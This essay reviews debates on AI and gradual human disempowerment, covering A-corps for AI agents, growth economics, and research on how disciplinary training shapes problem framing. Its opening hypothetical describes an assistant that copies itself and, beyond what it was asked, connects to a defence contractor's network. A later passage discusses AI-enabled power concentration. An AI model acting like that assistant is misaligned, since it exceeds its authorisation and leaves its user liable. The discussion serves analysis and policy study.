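*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. You let your AI assistant improve your home internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI is at your door because your household has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and no one admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

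To deal with such cases, the authors say, courts must be able to identify AI agents in two senses. "Thin" identity connects an agent's act to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with stable goals that a penalty could affect. To show why thick identity is needed, they compare AI agents to employees. Walmart should sometimes pay for its employees' wrongs, but it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart after an employee went on a murderous rampage. The employee knew what he was planning and could easily have stopped. An AI agent, too, will often know more about its plans than its owner does.

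Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's act, so a bank would not need to know which of 17 copies it was dealing with.

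This arrangement does not require the AI systems to care about the law. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and computing power to pursue them, and a court can take both away. The managers of an A-corp therefore have reason to avoid lawsuits and to keep out agents with other goals. Those that manage badly should eventually run out of money. Registration would have to be compulsory for agents that do significant business, and firms would have to check an agent's credentials much as banks check their customers' identities.

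The proposal gives victims a defendant to sue, but that defendant may not have enough money to compensate them. Suppose the imaginary welfare agency had an A-corp handle its claims. A family that wrongly lost its benefits could sue the A-corp, but the owners would normally lose no more than their stake. Arbel and colleagues reply that existing legal doctrines make owners liable in many cases where they could have prevented the harm, and that legislators could extend these doctrines if they proved too weak.

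They also consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. They answer that without A-corps, there is a good chance the returns from automation will go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people would still have the vote. This reply is the least convincing part of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about redistribution applies to it, because a state that lived on taxes from A-corps would have less reason to heed its voters.

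### An economy with the wrong goal

Ecological economists borrow the engineers' vocabulary. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy devoted to growth is itself misaligned, and that AI developed within it will probably be misaligned too. As evidence that growth is the wrong goal, they point out that humanity has crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", the limits of safe pressure on the Earth's natural systems, while billions of people still cannot meet their basic needs.

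O'Neill and colleagues' explanation is partly about competition. AI companies are racing for profit and market share, which discourages them from slowing down for safety. Another part of the explanation is the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce and sell more rather than just keep the savings. AI could similarly reduce the energy needed for each task and still increase total energy use. O'Neill and colleagues also claim that developers in a growth economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as its own goal. This claim needs more support than they give it, because a company can want endless growth in sales without putting that goal into its AI.

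They would replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several basic needs at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. The economist Kate Raworth pictures this as a doughnut, with human needs as the inner ring and ecological limits as the outer one. For AI, the practical measures include:

- caps on the energy that data centres use, or on computing itself;
- not-for-profit AI labs under collective ownership, or an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics;
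- citizens' assemblies on AI policy, so that experts do not decide it alone;
- a preference for AI tools that people use on specific problems over agents that act on their own.

O'Neill and colleagues also prefer guaranteed jobs to a universal basic income, because they fear that an income without work would leave people without a purpose. They support this concern with an analysis of 417 occupations. Based on 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate were on average less satisfying. With 2023 estimates, which account for language models, that relationship weakens or even reverses. This result counts against the idea that machines will mainly take the jobs nobody likes, although exposure to automation is not the same as replacement.

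Most of these measures need government action, and many need governments to act together. If one country capped computing on its own, it might lose its AI industry to a neighbour. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in their own limits on AI. The central claim is that advanced AI would be much less dangerous in an economy that did not pursue growth, but this is a forecast, and no rich country has tried to build such an economy.

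### Where the remedies conflict

Arbel and colleagues want the law to recognise companies run by AI agents, or A-corps, while O'Neill and colleagues want fewer agents. They disagree partly about what governments can prevent. If billions of agents are coming regardless, registered agents with assets that a court can seize are safer than anonymous ones. But if governments could keep most AI in the form of tools, recognising A-corps would needlessly create a class of wealthy organisations in which no human makes the decisions.

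Professional background is a poor guide to who takes which side. Kulveit and colleagues are AI researchers, but the restrictions they propose on AI systems owning assets put them closer to the ecological economists than to Arbel and his co-authors, two of whom are law professors. Legal scholars also disagree among themselves. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the ground that they would mostly be useful for crime. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are somewhere in between. They call AI an actor but avoid calling it a legal person, and they want its authority to lapse regularly, whereas an A-corp is supposed to last. From Kasy's point of view, a further danger is that once a court can name an AI company as the wrongdoer, the people who chose its objective may find it easier to escape notice.

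People who otherwise have much in common disagree about who should own AI labs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving half of the stock of the big American labs into a public fund. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes the plan from the left. It argues that managers want AI to turn skilled jobs into unskilled ones, and calls for a socialist movement against AI instead of a public stake in it. A fund that depended on the labs' profits might well have the same interest in cheap labour as the shareholders it replaced. O'Neill and colleagues would address this by removing the profit motive. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would rather have public, private and open-source developers compete so that none dominates. Their approach will appeal more to people who distrust the state, since a government that owned the leading labs would hold great power.

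Acemoglu and Johnson also differ from O'Neill and colleagues over growth. Acemoglu and Johnson hope for roughly the kind of machine that would double what each worker could produce. O'Neill and colleagues would welcome it only if people took the gain as shorter working hours, or if caps stopped the extra production from using more energy and materials.

### Named parties and enforceable remedies

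Despite these disagreements, the power framing adds to the engineers' account of gradual disempowerment by drawing attention to who benefits. Stead and Hobbs describe nearly the same mechanism as Kulveit and colleagues, but focus on what it would do for the ruler. A president with loyal AI systems would no longer have to worry about generals refusing an order or senior officials organising a coup. They define power concentration as extreme when AI allows a small group to disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

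Naming a beneficiary lets investigators find out who holds shares in a company, who sits on its board, which ministry signed the contract and which firms lobbied for it. It also helps them predict resistance. A cap on computing would hurt Nvidia and its largest customers, so anyone who proposes one should expect them to fight it.

The framing can also explain harm from a system that has no defect. Kasy's insurer has an accurate model and protects every patient's privacy. An engineer who asks whether the system does what people want will get one answer from the insurer and another from the patients, and better engineering will not reconcile them. Somebody has to decide whose interest comes first, and in many countries legislators already do this for insurance. They can decide openly and change the decision after an election.

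Legal remedies also have the advantage of binding people who disagree with them. A developer can ignore Edelman and colleagues' thick models of value, but it risks a penalty if it ignores a subpoena. Lawyers can also sometimes build on existing practices. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that members govern partly through software, American states keep registers of companies, and banks have to check who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues would extend these practices to AI agents.

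Compulsory disclosure could also supply evidence that the design framing needs. Anthropic chose to compare stronger and weaker agents, and to publish its finding that people with weaker agents got worse deals. An oversight body with the powers that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose could demand the same comparison from a company that would not run it voluntarily.

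## Does training change which problems people see?

Law students spend years learning to ask who owes what to whom, while computer science students learn to specify what a program should do and find out why it does something else. This training probably has some effect on how they later think about disempowerment. But students choose their subjects, and some may already have thought that way at eighteen. Psychologists and management researchers have been testing parts of this question since the 1950s, mostly with problems unrelated to AI.

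### The law of the instrument

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan gave the idea its best-known form in his 1964 book *The Conduct of Inquiry*, where he called it the law of the instrument. In a passage that Marshall (2011) reprints in *Give a Small Boy a Hammer*, Kaplan remarks that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything "needs pounding". He thought scientists similarly formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are skilled in.

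Kaplan's example is the selection of trainee pilots. One psychologist will interview the candidates in depth, another will give them projective tests such as inkblots, and a third will analyze questionnaires statistically. A fourth will dismiss the task as a practical matter beyond psychology, which cannot yet predict what a rat will do in a maze. A fifth will work separately on a mathematical model of learning.

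All five are psychologists, so the law is about techniques more than degrees. If it applies to AI, we would expect differences between people who build models and people who read contracts, even within the same department. The example also shows a weaker effect than the law describes, because the first three psychologists agree that somebody has to pick the pilots and differ only over how. In Schön's terms, they disagree about problem solving, whereas the dispute over disempowerment is mainly about problem setting.

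Kaplan saw some good in the law. He wrote that someone with a good idea should push it as far as it will go and leave others to limit it. He objected only when enthusiasts for one technique refused to call other techniques science.

Two years later the psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote the version most people now quote, in which someone whose only tool is a hammer treats everything as a nail. Unlike that person, Kaplan's scientists could learn or borrow another technique, but they prefer the one they are good at.

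"Trained incapacity" is an older and harsher idea, which Wais, in *Trained Incapacity*, traces to a 1914 book by the economist Thorstein Veblen. Veblen applied the phrase to business people. He thought their constant attention to profit had left them unable to appreciate what industry as a whole required. He added that a bigger problem might be their habit of disregarding everything except money and feeling righteous about it. In 1935 the critic Kenneth Burke extended the phrase to everyone, defining it as a condition in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". His example was chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings, and still come when the farmer rings it to punish them.

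The passages Wais found in which Veblen used the phrase "trained incapacity" are about commerce. Herman Kahn, however, wrote in *The Expert and Educated Incapacity* that Veblen had used it about people trained in engineering or sociology, which would make Veblen an early commentator on nearly the same dispute discussed here.

Kaplan thought that training always brings some trained incapacity, because people who have mastered one way of doing something find it harder to learn another. The ideas are still worth distinguishing because they make different predictions. Suppose a computer scientist blames bad design for the loss of human influence. If her only problem is Maslow's hammer, a course in political economy should help. If Kaplan's law describes her, she will discuss ownership sensibly when asked, but will otherwise start with what she knows how to fix. If she suffers from trained incapacity,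 asking her about it will not help much.

### How to raise Soviet crop yields

In 1983 the psychologist James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop yields after several years of low ones. Some participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, and others were political scientists with different specialties, such as Latin America. The rest were chemistry professors and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

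According to Schunn and Anderson's summary in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, both groups of political scientists spent a great deal of time working out what kind of problem they faced, then proposed a few rather abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument.

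The political scientists who did not study the Soviet Union are the most informative group here. They lacked the specialists' knowledge but also began by defining the problem. That habit seems to be associated with being a political scientist, whether or not graduate school produced it. The chemists were accomplished scientists but performed no differently from the students. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the same skills as the political scientists but known too little about the subject to use them.

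Kaplan's law predicts, more specifically, that chemists would turn a bad harvest into a chemical problem such as a shortage of fertiliser. We can't tell whether the chemists did this from the time people spent, the number of solutions they offered or the length of their arguments. The results fit better with the worry that people working outside their field may hurry past defining the problem and start listing remedies. An alignment researcher who writes about democracy and a law professor who proposes a system of digital keys for AI agents are both in the chemists' position.

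A second experiment suggests what such remedies might be like. Jan Maarten Schraagen (1993) asked psychologists and students to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists in taste, but their designs, though logical, were often unlikely to work for practical reasons. Schraagen's earlier report, *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (1990), describes how experts without the relevant knowledge compensate by dividing the problem into parts and working through them in a fixed order.

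These experts were all psychologists, so they were still working close to their own field. Harrison and Schunn (2004) tested people across more distant fields in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*. They recruited 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in the psychology of work and 33 undergraduates, and had everyone work in two simulated laboratories. In the biology task, participants had to find out how temperature, phosphorus, faecal matter and other features of the water affected a bacterium that gives fish open sores. In the psychology task, they investigated which qualities of a manager make staff appraisals more objective.

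A careful experimenter changes one variable at a time. The undergraduates changed an average of 1.42 from one experiment to the next, and the graduate students changed 1.23. The graduate students also had higher admission test scores, but these scores did not predict performance, so general ability probably does not explain the gap. The graduate students did about equally well in their own field and in the other one. With only 28 of them, the researchers could have missed a small disadvantage from working in an unfamiliar field, but they should have seen the large one that a strong version of trained incapacity would imply.

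The study is limited because Harrison and Schunn chose the question, the six variables and the measure of success. A political economist might have looked at the faecal matter and asked who was dumping sewage in the river and why nobody had stopped them, but the software did not allow that kind of answer.

### Twenty-three executives and a steel company

A better test of Kaplan's law lets people decide for themselves what the problem is. DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon did this in *Selective Perception* (1958). They gave 23 executives from one large manufacturer a long case study of a steel company, of the kind used in business schools, and asked each to write down the company's most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17.

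If department made no difference, chance alone would give the sales executives a lead at least this large 3 or 4 times in 100. That is respectable evidence, but it comes from six people. Three of the five outsiders who named sales worked in accounting, where they analysed the profitability of products. They had no sales background, but sales figures were part of their daily work. So the executives' current duties may have mattered more than anything they had learned earlier in their careers.

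James Walsh (1988) tried a similar exercise on a larger group of experienced managers and found much less of this narrowness. But Walsh had encouraged them to list many problems. Someone allowed to name only one will probably name the one they know best, even if they are aware of the others.

In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) replicated both studies and concluded that differences in procedure explained the conflicting results. Managers perceived problems more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more. Kaplan's law predicts this result and trained incapacity does not, at least for people who are trying to be helpful.

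Beyer and colleagues also found that most of the links between managers' experience and the problems they named were negative. Experience in some part of a business was more often associated with failing to mention certain kinds of problem than with mentioning a favourite kind, a pattern the researchers called "selective imperception". The effect did not seem to depend on managers' general beliefs about business, although Walsh and others had expected it to. If something similar happens in the AI debate, the best place to look for it is in what people leave out of their longer lists, such as the private actor's power that Edelman and colleagues described but did not count as a cause.

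All of these managers were reading about a company that was not theirs. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, instead studied top executives in their own organisations and found that the area an executive had worked in had no effect on which changes they noticed in the organisation's environment. This seriously challenges the popular belief, because real executives have something to lose when they miss a change. They also hear about changes from colleagues, newspapers and angry customers, and people who argue about AI for a living have similar sources. But noticing a change is easier than deciding what matters most. Two executives may both notice that a rival has cut its prices, and one may call it a marketing problem and the other a production cost problem.

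### When knowledge gets in the way

The managers could widen their view when asked, but in other settings people find it hard to put their knowledge aside. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, ran three experiments with puzzles that ask for a word that goes with each of three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but a baseball fan quickly thinks of "home", which doesn't fit "shot". People who knew a great deal about baseball did worse on puzzles like this one, even when Wiley warned them that their knowledge would mislead them.

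Wiley also reviews cases from real occupations. In one experiment, accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a new tax rule they had read about, which disallowed some standard deductions. In another, expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to a changed version of the game. The accountants and bridge experts had practised the old rules so thoroughly that they followed them almost automatically.

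These cases bear on disempowerment in a way the steel company does not, because AI may change rules that several professions rely on. Economists have learned that people displaced by machines usually find other work eventually. Lawyers have learned to look for the person behind a company's act. Programmers have learned that a fault has a location, and that whoever finds it can fix it. These are good rules based on a lot of experience, but if AI makes one less reliable, it could mislead the people who know it best.

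This evidence has limits. Experts usually beat novices in their own field, and Wiley designed her puzzles to find an exception. The puzzles also have a right answer, so a solver who gets stuck knows that something is wrong. Someone who has misjudged the cause of disempowerment may get no such signal for years.

### Training or selection?

If chemists and political scientists see different problems, the cause might be their training or the kinds of people who choose each field. Social scientists call the second possibility a selection effect, meaning that the groups differed before training. An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to law school or engineering school, but no university is going to do that. Most studies so far cannot separate the two explanations, though some come closer than others.

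| Study | Comparison | Could selection explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Voss and colleagues | Professors of two subjects, and students | Yes. People who enjoy defining problems may choose political science. |
| Harrison and Schunn | Graduate students and undergraduates | Partly. Test scores do not explain the gap, but keen experimenters may be likelier to go to graduate school. |
| Dearborn and Simon | Executives from different departments | Yes, and so could their current duties. |
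| Beyer and colleagues | Managers with different instructions and careers | Instructions probably explain the broader answers. Selection could explain the links with experience. |
| Wiley | People who knew much or little about baseball | Less easily. The harm appeared where baseball pointed to a wrong answer. |

The next best thing to random assignment is to test the same people before and after their training. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett did this in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988). They studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, testing some of them at the start of their courses and again two years later. The tests covered three skills: statistical reasoning about everyday events, the logic of "if" statements, and spotting confounded variables, as when a school tries a new textbook and a new teacher in the same year and nobody can tell which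 one helped.

Training in psychology and medicine led to large gains in the first two skills. Students of psychology, medicine and law all improved at reasoning with "if", while chemistry students did not improve at any of the three skills. Because each student was compared with their own earlier performance, the gains cannot simply reflect how good the students were when they arrived. The pattern also matches what the courses teach. But people who choose psychology might have picked up statistics faster whatever they studied. And since the research that students had to criticise was social science, psychology students may have learned which confounders are common in that field without becoming better critics of research in general.

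An example in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* shows how such a skill can change what someone sees as the problem. A woman has an excellent meal at a restaurant, goes back, and is disappointed. When asked why, first-year students almost always suggest a cause, such as a change of chef. Graduate students in psychology usually give a statistical answer. Excellent meals are uncommon, so the meal after one will probably be worse even if the restaurant hasn't changed. A first-year student might therefore try to find out what changed at the restaurant, while a graduate student would see nothing that needs explaining.

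The study by Lehman and colleagues is the best evidence that training can affect how people define problems, but it is indirect. They measured whether people could apply a rule, not whether students came to blame different people or institutions for the same misfortune.

Michael Mumford and colleagues (2010) found evidence against an effect of training. They gave 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences a series of problems from their fields and scored several creative skills, including how well the students defined a problem. Scores differed by field but not by stage of the doctorate. If doctoral training caused the differences between fields, we would expect at least some change in scores as students progressed.

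That looks like selection, but there are other explanations. Most of these students had already studied related subjects for years as undergraduates, and the training that mattered may have happened then. They also worked on problems from their own fields, which could partly explain differences between biologists and social scientists. Lehman and colleagues had the stronger design for detecting change, because they followed the same individuals, while Mumford and colleagues compared different students at different stages. The two results are compatible, because graduate school could teach people particular rules of reasoning without much changing their general approach to problems.

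### Brain scanners and social surroundings

The largest of these studies is also the closest to the dispute over AI, because it measured what scientists believe about causes. Sulik, Rim and colleagues surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and neighbouring fields for *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*. They asked for views on 16 disputed questions, including whether anyone can usefully study human behaviour without reference to people's social surroundings. They also asked what methods the researchers used and measured traits such as tolerance of ambiguity.

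On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the importance of social surroundings at 74 on average. Researchers who used brain imaging rated it about 12 points lower than those who did not, and researchers who used mathematical models rated it about 9 points lower. A brain scanner generally holds one person at a time, which limits what researchers can study with it but is no reason to think that other people matter less to human behaviour. The brain imagers' lower ratings are very much what Kaplan would have predicted, although their average was still well on the "social" side of the scale.

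Personality also mattered, but less. People who tolerate ambiguity were more willing to explain behaviour by social surroundings, with a correlation of 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in answers. They were also more sceptical that people act from rational self-interest, with a slightly stronger correlation of 0.18, or about 3 percent of the variation. When Sulik and colleagues analysed all the factors together, similarity in methods predicted similarity in views about twice as strongly as similarity in cognitive traits did. The traits still predicted views to some extent among researchers with similar methods and topics.

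Sulik and colleagues are careful not to conclude that tools shape beliefs. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show which came first. Most graduate students choose their laboratory, and a student who finds social explanations unappealing may look for one with a scanner. Similar differences appear outside psychology. Robinson, Gonnerman and O'Rourke compared physical, life and social scientists on philosophical questions about research and found differences on six of the prompts. That study cannot show the order of events either.

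### How strong is the law, and does it apply to a long debate?

Kaplan's law seems to describe a real but modest tendency. It shows most clearly when people can give only one answer, and it weakens when someone asks them for more. Much of the evidence comes from small groups or from comparisons whose results selection could explain. Trained incapacity has less support as a general account of experts, though Wiley's puzzles make it plausible where old rules have stopped working. None of the experiments comes close to showing that computer scientists can't understand an argument about ownership, or that lawyers can't understand one about a badly chosen objective.

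It is hard to say whether the tendency is weaker or stronger in a debate that lasts for years. Voss and Schraagen gave people no chance to try out their ideas and correct them. Participants in the AI debate can read their critics, talk to colleagues in other departments and change their minds. Many also write at length, so they have room to discuss more than one cause. Kulveit and colleagues discussed taxes, lobbying and democratic procedures, much as managers named more kinds of problem when researchers encouraged them to.

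People in an experiment, however, have to work on the problem they are given, while researchers can choose. Someone who is good at proving theorems about AI systems can spend a whole career on questions that call for theorems. Kaplan was writing about this kind of choice, which an hour in a laboratory can hardly capture. Professional life also tends to reward people for one clear contribution. An author who has to state the problem and her paper's solution in a single paragraph is in much the same position as Dearborn and Simon's executives.

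A person's current job may matter as much as her education. Schunn and Anderson cite experiments in which people were less likely to isolate the effect of each variable when they were trying to produce a good result than when they were trying to find out how something worked. An alignment researcher at an AI company has to produce a good result, a system that works as intended, so a political economist who took that job might soon start to describe problems as an engineer would.

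Degrees are a crude measure of training. Rice University's *New measure captures how scientists’ identities shift across academic disciplines* describes a scale researchers developed to measure how closely scientists remain tied to the field of their doctorate, based on their department, their main professional association, where they publish, how their peers see them and how they see themselves. Kasy, an economist with expertise in machine learning, would be hard to place by doctorate alone.

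A proper test of the law for AI could borrow from several of these studies. Researchers could give new students of computer science, law and economics the story of the imaginary welfare agency that dismissed its caseworkers, ask what went wrong, and ask the same students again three years later. Half the students would name one problem, and half would name as many as they could. Differences on the first day would point to selection, and differences that grew over the three years would point to training. If the gap between fields appeared only among students who had to name a single problem, the two sides of the AI debate may see much the same problems and disagree about which to put first.

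## How do schools and research communities pass on a framing?

Researchers can watch teachers to see how schools pass on a framing. Students who work through hundreds of exercises learn the techniques of their subject and also what its exercises usually leave out. Later, they learn the framing from colleagues, funders and web forums instead of teachers.

### Exercises that arrive with the problem defined

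A typical exercise for first-year engineers gives the length of a beam and the load on it, and asks whether the beam will hold. Somebody else has already decided that there should be a building and where it should go, so the student only has to draw a diagram, pick the equations and calculate.

Gary Downey, who works in science and technology studies (the study of how people make and use scientific and technical knowledge), thinks engineers get too much of this. According to Virginia Tech's *Gary Downey to address World Engineering Congress* (2005), the organisers of a chemical engineering congress asked him to be provocative, and he offered a talk called "Are Engineers Losing Control of Technology?" He wanted courses to move from "problem solving" to "problem definition and solution". Students would still learn the mathematics, but they would also practise defining problems with people who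 see them differently. Schön made a similar complaint about road planners, but Downey finds the cause in the curriculum.

Engineers also learn to define a system's boundary before doing anything else. In the National Academies' *Engineering in an Increasingly Complex Society*, Eugene Ferguson recalls that his teachers told him to start a design by drawing a circle around the system, so that he could control whatever crossed it. Kulveit and colleagues do something similar with a whole economy, so the habit need not narrow anyone's view. But the engineer still has to decide what belongs inside the circle, and the beam exercise gives her no practice at that.

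### Do engineering students stop caring about the public?

Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, tried to measure one effect of this education in *Trained to Disengage?* (2010). Cech followed 245 students at MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College who entered engineering in 2003 and stayed in it. The students rated how important several things were to a successful career. Between their first and third years, the average rating for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55 out of 5. Understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, while professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19.

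Cech's 2014 article *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, which became very influential among engineering ethics teachers, used a larger sample of 326 students. One measure combined four questions about how much students cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average fell from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the last. Cech also found that concern for public welfare did not return among graduates who took engineering jobs.

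Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs: that social and political questions lie outside "real" engineering, that technical skills are separate from social ones and more valuable, and that people succeed or fail through their own talent and effort. In a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes, she warns that public welfare may get "defined out of engineering problems". The third belief matters for disempowerment because someone who thinks that people mostly get what they deserve has little reason to ask how much bargaining power they had.

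Students who thought their programme stressed ethics, policy and a broad education tended to keep more of their concern for public welfare. Cech calls this a causal effect, which goes too far. The same students described both their programmes and themselves, so those who cared about public welfare may have noticed more of it in their lectures. The link is also weak, since a programme's emphasis, gender and choice of college together accounted for less than 6 percent of the variation in how students' social concern changed. Cech also had no comparison group, such as history students, whose concern may also decline by the age of 22.

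Howland, Jesiek and colleagues asked nearly the same four questions at other universities and found no significant change (*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, 2024).

| | Cech | Howland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 326 | 278 |
| Started college | 2003 | 2015 |
| Where | MIT, UMass Amherst, Smith, Olin | Arizona State, Brigham Young, Colorado School of Mines, Purdue |
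| First-year average | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Final-year average | 2.74 | 2.95 |

Both samples are unusual. More than half of Cech's 326 students were at MIT, and the later group had volunteered for a survey about ethics. The later students were at college during the 2016 election and the arguments about race that followed. Their concern for promoting racial understanding rose, whereas in Cech's 2010 results it fell further than the other three items. The news may therefore influence such answers as much as the curriculum does.

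Concern for the public differs from the power framing. A student can care deeply about people in need and conclude that she should build them a better system. Another result from Howland and colleagues is more revealing. They asked students to rate seven considerations in engineering work. In all three surveys, health and safety came first and social considerations came last, although the researchers admit that "social" is a vague word.

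Adding social content to a course may not change this. *Integrating Social Justice and Political Engagement into Engineering* describes several ways engineers have brought in "social" aspects while leaving out the politics. For example, a class could interview families about a confusing benefits website without discussing why the agency dismissed the caseworkers who used to help them.

### Law students learn which facts count

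Elizabeth Mertz, an anthropologist and law professor, found that law schools teach something closer to the engineers' circle than to a search for power. *Teaching Lawyers the Language of Law* (Mertz 2000) describes how her team taped the whole first semester of a Contracts course at each of eight American law schools. Observers in the classrooms noted who spoke, for how long, and whether the professor had called on them. The schools ranged from elite to local, and the professors had quite different philosophies of teaching, but they all passed on much the same way of reading a dispute.

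New law students tend to retell a case as a story about people. The American Bar Foundation's *The Language of Law School* (2007) describes a class on the case of an entertainer who said that a plastic surgeon had disfigured her. A student began to explain what the entertainer had wanted, but the professor interrupted and asked, four times in all, how the case had reached the appeal court, to which the answer was that somebody had appealed. From many exchanges like this, students learn to ask which court decided a case, what it had the authority to decide and which earlier cases bound it.

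Professors sometimes let a class discuss the social background of a dispute, but they accepted loose guesses about it while demanding great precision about the legal text. A student could easily conclude that claims about society don't need evidence.

Mertz thinks this filter has benefits. It lets a lawyer defend someone whom the neighbours have already condemned, and it makes sure that both sides get a hearing. Its drawback is that the law can absorb any amount of social detail without changing its basic assumptions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the example of gig workers whose pay a platform sets by algorithm. A first-year student will want to know whether a worker accepted the terms, which the worker did by clicking a button. If the student starts to explain why the worker had no better offer, the professor interrupts.

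The tapes are good evidence of what professors rewarded in eight classrooms, but weaker evidence of what the students believed ten years later, after they had taken other courses and worked with real clients. Mertz also cites several studies in which law students lost interest in public-interest careers during law school. If those studies are right, the decline Cech found may be less specific to engineering than it looks.

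### Solved political problems

Economics has a similar filter, which the economist Abba Lerner described in 1972. He wrote that "an economic transaction is a solved political problem", and that economics had become the queen of the social sciences by choosing such problems as its domain. When a baker sells a loaf, nobody disputes that she had the right to sell it or that the customer may take it home. Laws and customs settled those questions long ago, often after a fight, so an economist can study the price without reopening them.

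Treating political problems as settled works well when economists study the market for bread. With AI, many of those problems are still unsolved, such as who may train a model on a person's work, or whether an agency may replace the official who hears an appeal. An economist who treats these matters as settled will analyse the resulting market but miss the dispute that produced it. Lerner's remark about his profession is an observation, not a measurement, and it plainly doesn't fit the economists Kasy and Acemoglu, though they have to argue against a habit that many of their colleagues take for granted.

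The law and political economy movement also began as a revolt against ordinary legal training. Britton-Purdy and colleagues complained that their own profession treated markets as neutral. So an alignment researcher who looks for a badly specified objective is probably using what her teachers taught her, while a legal scholar who looks for power is often rejecting part of what hers taught.

If standard legal training were enough to shape a framing, we would expect most lawyers to respond to AI agents by fitting them into existing categories. Arbel and colleagues do roughly that when they adapt the corporation into the A-corp. The lawyers who talk about power must have picked up that framing from earlier political commitments, experience in practice, or other scholars.

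### What counts as knowing something

Researchers pick up an "epistemic culture" from one another. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used this term for the practices, tools and standards of evidence by which a field decides what it knows. In her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*, she compared particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists after observing both for years.

The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds of people or more, on experiments that took decades. They saw only traces in a detector, and most of those came from something other than the particles they were looking for. They therefore put enormous effort into understanding their equipment and its errors, because a result meant little until they knew everything else that could have produced it.

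The biologists worked in small groups at laboratory benches, where each person had her own project. When a procedure failed, they usually changed something and tried again until it worked, without stopping to find out why it had failed. They had less need to understand a failure because they could repeat an experiment within days, though a physicist might find this careless. The first name on a biology paper usually belonged to the person who had done most of the work, while the physicists listed everyone in alphabetical order.

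Both groups were competent scientists who wanted the truth, yet they disagreed about what it took to establish it. People who study disempowerment differ similarly. Heitzig and Potham support their measure of power with theorems about tiny imaginary worlds. A legal scholar may rely on close reading of statutes and cases, and Acemoglu and Johnson rely on centuries of economic history. Each could reasonably find the others' evidence weak. So an alignment researcher may set aside a claim about ownership because nobody has stated it precisely enough to test, whatever she thinks of its politics.

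Knorr Cetina chose two very different sciences, and a few laboratories can't represent all of either. Her comparison also doesn't settle how far the cultures are sensible responses to what the scientists study, since protons and cells call for different methods. Differences over disempowerment are harder to justify this way, because people with different methods are trying to explain the same event.

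### What the builders of expert systems left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did this kind of fieldwork in AI laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s. Many researchers were then building expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist such as a doctor by following rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist and entered the answers into the program as rules.

Forsythe's *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) begins with what AI builders called "work". When Forsythe asked about their own work, they talked about designing systems and writing code. They left out the meetings, teaching, correspondence, fundraising and computer maintenance that took up much of their day. Forsythe noticed that they treated the specialists they interviewed in the same way. They recorded the rules a doctor could state in an interview, but missed the skills with patients and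 colleagues that a doctor would never think to mention.

The finished systems had a well-known weakness that builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". A program would perform impressively on familiar cases and then fail absurdly on one just outside them. The builders regarded this as a technical fault, but Forsythe argued that it also came from their unspoken assumptions about what knowledge is.

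Her argument applies well to the imaginary welfare agency. Suppose a caseworker notices that a form is missing, remembers that the applicant has just left hospital and phones the applicant's sister. No rulebook contains that step, and the records may show only that the form arrived late. A developer who builds a replacement from the rulebook and the records will unintentionally leave out the phone call. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this kind of discretion.

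Forsythe knew the field unusually well for an outsider. Both her parents worked in computing, and she later wrote an essay about doing research "in my parents' field". But she studied only a few laboratories. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Roy objects that she focused narrowly on knowledge engineers and missed the wider AI community. That community has since moved from writing rules to building systems that learn from data.

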